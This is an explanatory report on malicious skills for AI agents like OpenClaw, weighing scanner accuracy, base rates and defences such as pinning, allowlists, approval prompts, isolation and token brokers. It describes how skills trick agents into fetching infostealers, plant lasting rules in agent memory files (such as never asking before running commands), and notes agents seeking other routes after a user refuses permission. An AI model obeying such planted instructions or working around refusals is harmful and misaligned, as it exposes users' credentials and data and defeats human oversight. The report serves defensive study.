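The sandbox record helped most, but it included the sandbox agent's opinion of the skill as well as what the skill did. The researchers told the agent, which ran on Opus 4.8, to skip unsafe instructions and write down why, and the final judges, which ran on Qwen models, received those explanations. The researchers tried to separate the agent's statements from recorded actions, but some of the improvement may still come from having another capable model read the skill. They didn't test that separately.

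Rule matches alone were a poor guide to whether a skill was malicious. One set of general malware rules averaged 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one. Long, complicated skills contain more material that can match a rule, even when they are harmless.

One of the five false alarms was another case of the converter problem, but here the scanner rejected the legitimate version. The skill, research-lookup, contained instructions to install a tool with the command from the tool maker's own documentation, and it used a key to log in to a paid service. The scanner's report described the installation command as harmless, and the sandbox score was below the threshold for malware. The scanner's final verdict was still malicious, with a score of 92 out of 100.

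Five false alarms among only 60 harmless skills are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 18%. The researchers took some of these skills from a curated list without checking them, so a skill counted as a false alarm could in principle be malicious.

Published scores also depend heavily on the model inside the scanner and the skills in the test. Three teams tested Cisco's scanner, each with a different language model. It flagged 37% of harmless skills in Guo and colleagues' test, 46% in Ou and colleagues' and 67% in Truong-Le and colleagues'. A marketplace that runs a scanner with a cheaper model than the published test used may not get the same results.

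### A sandbox detector with few false alarms

Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology found that disguised versions of malicious skills passed most static scanners. They then built SkillDetonate, which runs a skill in a sandbox and judges it by its behaviour. It has the lowest false-alarm rate among sandbox detectors. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports the results of the July study.

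SkillDetonate watches the requests that programs make to the operating system, because a program that steals a password has to read it and send it somewhere, whatever its code or documentation looks like. SkillDetonate marks sensitive data when a skill reads it and follows the mark through files, other programs, the network and the agent's context. If marked data leaves the machine, that is direct evidence of a leak.

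The scanner detected 97% of attacks researchers constructed, with about 2% false alarms, and 87% of real malicious skills. Disguising the skills made little difference to either detection rate. Each test takes about two and a half minutes, which is slow for a scan but acceptable if a marketplace runs it once before publishing a skill.

The sandbox test missed real malicious skills mainly because the agent never carried out the harmful part, so there was nothing to record. A more cautious agent can thus make the test less sensitive. The 2% rate comes from the test with constructed attacks and could be higher among the odd and badly documented skills on a real marketplace.

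### What an alarm means

A detector that catches 97% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones sounds reliable enough to block whatever it flags. Whether it is depends on how many of the skills are malicious to begin with. If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are true is

*d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

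The table applies this to 100,000 skills at two rates of malicious skills from earlier surveys. Liu and colleagues found 0.16% across two large indexes, and Koi found about 12% on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign.

| | 0.16% malicious | 12% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 12,000 |
| Malicious skills flagged | 155 | 11,640 |
| Malicious skills missed | 5 | 360 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 1,997 | 1,760 |
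| Share of alarms that are true | 7% | 87% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. At the lower rate, the 2% of harmless skills it wrongly flags far outnumber all the malicious ones. Using the 87% detection rate for real skills hardly changes the result, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless skills. For half of the alarms to be true at the lower rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 640 harmless skills.

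The precision figures from MalSkillBench have the same problem, because half of the skills in that test were malicious. Sentry's scanner had a precision of 80.5% there. If only 0.16% of skills were malicious and the scanner's error rates stayed the same, only about one in 150 of its alarms would be correct.

### Automatic blocking and human review

If a marketplace blocked every skill that the sandbox detector flagged, it would remove about 13 legitimate skills for each malicious one at the lower rate. At the higher rate, it would remove between six and seven malicious skills for each legitimate one. Blocking every flagged skill therefore makes sense during a campaign like ClawHavoc but is much harder to justify in an ordinary month. Even then, a marketplace can automatically block skills on stronger evidence, such as a match with the fingerprint of known malware.

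For other alarms, the marketplace can hold the skill until a person reviews it. A mistaken hold delays an honest author, while a missed infostealer can steal users' passwords, so a marketplace can reasonably accept many mistaken holds, up to the limit of its reviewers' time. OpenClaw says ClawHub scans thousands of new skills and versions a day. Suppose there are 3,000, of which 0.16% are malicious, and each alarm takes a person 15 minutes to check. The sandbox detector would raise about 65 alarms a day, around five of them true, and two people could review them. Sentry's scanner, at its false-alarm rate from MalSkillBench, would raise about 700 and need 22 people.

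A second detector could reduce that work. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 79% of the skills flagged by both would be malicious, compared with 7% of those flagged by one. But scanners' mistakes are often related. A rule, a language model and a sandbox test can all flag a legitimate skill for the same reason, for example because it downloads and runs an installer, as research-lookup does. A second check is more useful if it adds new information, such as whether the installer's address appears on its maker's website.

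ClawHub's three verdicts work similarly. It blocks only the skills it rates malicious and leaves suspicious ones available with a warning. But it gave that warning to 37.8% of the skills in its data. If the overall rate of malicious skills were as low as 0.3%, only about one in 100 skills with the warning would be malicious, even if they included every malicious skill. Users who see a warning on more than a third of skills will probably learn to ignore it.

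In this example, a clean result is more informative than an alarm. About one in 20,000 skills that pass the sandbox detector is malicious at the lower rate, and about one in 240 at the higher rate. These figures hold only if attackers don't adapt to the detector and skills don't change after the test. Attackers on real marketplaces have adapted to detectors and changed skills after testing, so the actual risk from a skill that passes is higher by an unknown amount.

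## Limiting the damage when an agent is deceived

Scanners miss some malicious skills, and agents obey some of those, so other defences have to work after an agent has been deceived. In the converter example, a user must install the transcription skill, and the agent must download and run the false converter. The infostealer must then find something valuable and send it out, and the thief must use it before the owner notices. Users can interfere at each of these points, but the measures differ in how burdensome they are and how well they have been tested.

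### Fixing the version

A user can pin a skill to a version that someone has reviewed, so that the publisher's later changes don't arrive unnoticed. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes an installer that keeps the hash of the reviewed files, compares it with the hash of whatever it downloads, and stops if the two differ. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a lockfile that lists the exact version and hash of every skill an agent has. OpenClaw offers some of these protections. According to its *Skills CLI* page, users can request a particular version from ClawHub, and OpenClaw records the hashes of the files it installs.

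Pinning a skill to one version stops an update from turning a good skill into a bad one. In the Paperclip campaign on skills.sh, anyone who had installed and pinned the copied skills before 11 July would have kept the clean setup documents, but anyone who did so later would have pinned the malicious version. Pinning also gives no protection if the skill's files stay the same and only the page behind a link changes, as in the AIR test that Hoppe examined.

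The case for fixing versions therefore rests on one real campaign and on argument, not on a controlled test. It also assumes that the software checks the hash. GitLab's April 2026 security advisory, *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp*, says that OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing such checks. OpenClaw now says it checks the downloaded bytes of newer plugin packages. Fixing versions also delays security repairs, because a skill receives none until somebody reviews the new version.

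### Checking the publisher

Checking who published a skill can stop a user from installing an imitation. ClawHub rejects listings that publishers tag with words OpenClaw reserves, such as "official", "verified" or "trusted". OpenClaw's verification command shows a link to a skill's source only if ClawHub has established the source itself, rather than relying on an address the publisher declared.

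OpenClaw also checks ClawHub's verdict before it downloads a skill, unless the skill comes from an official publisher. An attacker who steals an official publisher's account could therefore distribute a malicious skill that bypasses this check.

An identity check would have helped against the Paperclip copies, whose publisher had a name very close to the real one, but it helps much less against a new publisher who imitates nobody. Unit 42 recommends checking publishers but also reading every line of a skill's files, presumably because a publisher can use a real name and still have bad intentions. Verifying the author of a transcription skill also doesn't establish who owns the converter's address. A user who installs only from well-known publishers avoids most of this risk but gives up most of the marketplace. These conclusions again rest on a few incidents and an argument.

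### Blocking unlisted addresses

An agent with an unrestricted shell can contact any address on the internet. The user can instead list the addresses it needs and route its traffic through a program that blocks the rest. The program can then stop the attack when the agent tries to download the infostealer or when the infostealer tries to send out what it finds. Schmotz and colleagues' false backup failed in the web version of Claude because network access was restricted in this way.

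Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested how well sandboxing protects a coding agent and how much it interferes with useful work. They gave the agent jobs such as uploading a status report, and added instructions that tried to make it leak a secret. With strict sandboxing they saw no harm from the attacks, but useful work succeeded in only 6 of 8 cases in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in the other. They then had a separate program send approved requests on the agent's behalf. The uploads worked again, but secrets also leaked in requests to the approved service, because the approval covered where the data went and not what it contained.

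A list of allowed websites is often too coarse. The Windows archive in ClawHavoc was in a stranger's GitHub account, so a list that allowed all of GitHub would have let it through. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training models, describes finer rules that also depend on the folder on the site and the kind of request, so they can allow downloads from a project but block uploads to it. The same system can also switch to a different set of rules after it prepares a job and before the agent runs its first command.

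Filters can have gaps too. *Tracekit Box* (2026) recounts a case that OpenAI reported in September, which involved no attacker. A research agent reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses, a route the network filter didn't cover.

Even a perfect filter depends on someone deciding which addresses to allow. When the agent asks for access to converter-files.example, the user has to judge whether that address belongs to the converter's maker, which can't be determined from the skill's text.

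### Asking a person before a download runs

If the download gets through, the harness can still ask the user for approval before the agent runs it. This doesn't help when the agent relays the command for the user to run, because the user pastes it into a Terminal window that the harness doesn't control. Most of ClawHavoc's instructions worked this way.

Users also accept 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

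The testers weren't working on their own computers, so they had less to lose than a real user. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic published the result while announcing a product that replaces most of these requests. But the refusal rate was so low that real users could refuse much more often and still approve many dangerous commands. A thief can also make an installation look routine, while the commands in the test were plainly dangerous.

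For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%). Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, though few people overstate how careless they are.

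Even more careful users would have trouble judging an agent's requests for permission, because the requests often leave out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a short setup command shows the command but not what the script it runs will do. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route when a user refuses permission.

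*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested an added approval layer for OpenClaw on 47 attack scenarios. The layer and the model's own resistance together defended against up to 91.5% of them. But the test had no human operators, so it can't show how often people would have refused approval.

Claude Code now asks users for approval less often. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used auto mode by default, in which a second model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. In Anthropic's study, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. Injection attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with a similar automatic review and 19.03% of the time with full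 access.

The Claude result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, since only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models with no checks. The attacks also came through web pages and tools rather than installed skills. Auto mode checks whether an action fits what the user wants, and installing a converter fits a request for a transcript quite well. Its success rate against a false prerequisite is unknown. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends using auto mode in an isolated environment.

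It is probably most useful to let an automatic check handle routine commands and ask the user only before a newly downloaded program first runs. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do read some questions, although many of those refusals will have been about design rather than safety. The request should also include information from a source other than the skill. VirusTotal describes an experimental plugin that shows the agent a file's VirusTotal record before the agent uses the file. The plugin's strict setting blocks only files already listed as malicious on VirusTotal, so a new infostealer would get past it.

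### Isolating the agent from files and keys

If the infostealer runs, it can steal only what it can reach, which may be very little on a separate computer or in a container that holds just the files for the current job. Isolation is often up to the user. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and rates Codex's built-in sandbox the most serious. Claude Code also has one, but users have to turn it on.

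Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, compared OpenClaw with two hardened versions, using five models. On the 100 of their 406 tasks that involved malicious skills, attacks succeeded an average of 68% of the time on OpenClaw and 64% on NemoClaw, which runs the agent's tools under a separate user account. The rate was 25% on SeClaw, which adds eight kinds of defence.

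Niu and colleagues conclude from NemoClaw's result that coarse separation contributes little. That is right for their test, but they had put the credentials in the agent's own workspace, where a separate account doesn't protect them. The result doesn't show how well separation works when the credentials are stored elsewhere.

SeClaw gained part of its advantage by giving up a feature, the ability to load plugins bundled with skills. Attacks through these plugins had succeeded against every model on the other two systems. Before each operation, SeClaw also limits what a skill may do, and this cut the success rate of attacks in skills' written instructions by 28 percentage points. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, was better protected against malicious skills, with the attack success rate falling from 54% to 18%, although it gained almost nothing from SeClaw over the whole set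 of tasks.

Isolating an agent in a sandbox leaves two large gaps. First, *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that a sandbox can't prevent harm that stays within the permissions it grants. A transcription agent needs access to recordings, for example, so an attacker who deceives it can steal them. Second, the agent's finished work has to leave the sandbox at some point. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested attacks that leave a harmful file among a developer's work. Against one ordinary sandbox, all eight succeeded when the developer later ran the files outside it.

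*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested how strict limits affect agents. It gave twelve models 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions and then with a list of allowed addresses, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. The restrictions made seven tasks impossible. Every model did worse, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

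Much of that loss may come from removing administrator rights, a restriction that most people already accept for ordinary programs. GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex fell from 71.9% to 56.6% when it lost only those rights, and to 53.9% when network and file limits were added. Grok 4.5 fell from 82.0% to 73.0% without administrator rights and scored 74.9% under the full restrictions. Network and file limits therefore seem to reduce performance fairly little for an agent that already runs without administrator rights, though with three attempts per task the small differences they made could be chance. The tests contained no attacks, so they measure only how much the restrictions reduce performance.

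Davidovich and colleagues based the restrictions on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the US standards institute NIST published in 2020. The catalogue includes control of network boundaries, control of access to information, and least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights it needs. These controls apply to agents as they do to any other software, but someone still has to work out which files and network addresses a transcription skill needs.

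### Short-lived credentials

A thief who has copied a key can use it until it expires or its owner cancels it. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) therefore recommends keeping long-lived keys out of the agent's settings files. A separate program called a broker holds the keys and gives the agent a token that works only briefly and for one task. For example, an agent that uploads transcripts might get a token that can add files to one folder for an hour.

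This limits what a thief can do with stolen credentials but doesn't prevent the theft. Sometimes it helps only slightly. The Paperclip infostealer, for example, sent everything it found in a single message, and a receiving program could have used the data within seconds. It also protects only the credentials that the broker manages, which leaves out browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, the main targets of ClawHavoc's malware.

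There is good evidence that agents expose credentials. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that 12 of 14 attempts to obtain credentials succeeded on QClaw, an OpenClaw variant. The claim that short-lived tokens reduce losses from malicious skills is supported only by an argument, though a strong one, because an expired token is useless to anyone who has it. Most of the work is in setting up the broker, and some services offer only long-lived keys.

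### Cleaning up after an infection

When ClawHub removes a malicious skill, it protects people who haven't installed the skill yet. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* page lists sanctions including hidden content, removed listings and banned accounts, all of which apply to the marketplace. A copy on a user's computer stays there until the user deletes it. The uninstall command removes the skill's folder and lockfile entry, but not a program that the agent installed on the skill's instructions.

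Deleting a skill does not remove what it has written elsewhere. OpenClaw reads several text files when it starts work, including SOUL.md, which describes its character, and AGENTS.md, which contains standing rules. VirusTotal describes a skill called "devinism" whose installer adds reminders to both files. The skill's author called it harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to add a rule that the agent should never ask before running commands. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that instructions planted in MEMORY.md, where an agent keeps notes between sessions, can remain indefinitely after the skill is deleted.

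Niu and colleagues tried to plant instructions or weakened settings that would affect a later session. On OpenClaw, they succeeded in 10% of cases with Opus 4.6 and 78% with GPT-5.1-Codex. SeClaw's memory checks and saved snapshots changed the success rate by only about one percentage point on the attacks they were designed to prevent. For now, a person has to read the files that store the agent's instructions and settings, and compare them with a copy from before the skill was installed, if there is one.

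There are other places to look:

- Scheduled jobs. Unit 42 found that some early ClawHub skills, posing as updaters, had set up jobs that kept contacting the attackers' server after the skill was gone.
- Login keys. A skill called "evilweather" showed the weather and tried to add its author's key to the list of people allowed to log in to the machine.
- Agent settings. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, found settings files that sent Claude Code's traffic, including the user's prompts and code, through an unknown company's server.

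Malware can delete itself, as the Paperclip program did, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the machine is clean. If an infostealer may have run, the safest course is to disconnect the computer, save any logs and reinstall the system. Logs are often missing, as only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they recorded or audited their agents' actions. Most of the others would struggle to work out what a thief had taken.

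The user should replace the credentials from a different, clean device, because malware that is still running can steal the new ones too. Changing a password may not be enough if the thief has a session cookie, so the user should also sign out of all sessions. The user also has to cancel and reissue keys for paid services. A cryptocurrency wallet's private key can't be changed, so its owner has to move the money to a new wallet, preferably before taking any of these other steps.

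### One installation with every measure in place

Suppose Nadia, a freelance journalist, runs OpenClaw in a container on her laptop. The container holds her recordings and a one-hour token for uploading articles to a newspaper. The container can connect only to the model's provider and the newspaper's website, and OpenClaw asks her before it runs a new program. She installs the thief's transcription skill and pins its version.

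The agent tries to download the converter, but the filter blocks the download. The agent tells her that it can't continue, and that she can either allow the address or install the converter herself with the command in the skill's instructions.

| Measure | If she allows the address | If she uses her own Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | No help, because the false step was there from the start | No help |
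| Publisher check | No help, because the account is new and imitates nobody | No help |
| Address list | Open to the thief's address | Doesn't cover her Terminal |
| Approval | One chance to refuse | No request appears |
| Isolation | Protects her browser and other files, but not the recordings | Doesn't cover her Terminal |
| One-hour token | Limits misuse of the newspaper account | Limits misuse of that account only |

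Allowing the address is the less harmful choice, but Nadia may not realise that it also lets the infostealer send her recordings to the address it came from. If they include interviews with confidential sources, losing them may be worse than losing a password, and no later clean-up will get them back. A rule that allowed the address only during setup, before she put any recordings in the container, would stop the infostealer from sending them there.

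An attacker can get around the container by asking the user, instead of the agent, to run a command. If she does so in her Terminal, the infostealer runs outside the container with all her permissions. The measures that depend on the container don't apply, so it can steal her data despite her precautions.

Nadia can avoid both outcomes by getting the converter from a source the skill's author doesn't control, such as her operating system's software catalogue, and putting it in the container before she installs the skill. The agent then has no reason to download anything, so she can treat any request to do so as a warning. This takes a few minutes for each program and works only for skills whose requirements she can identify and find elsewhere.
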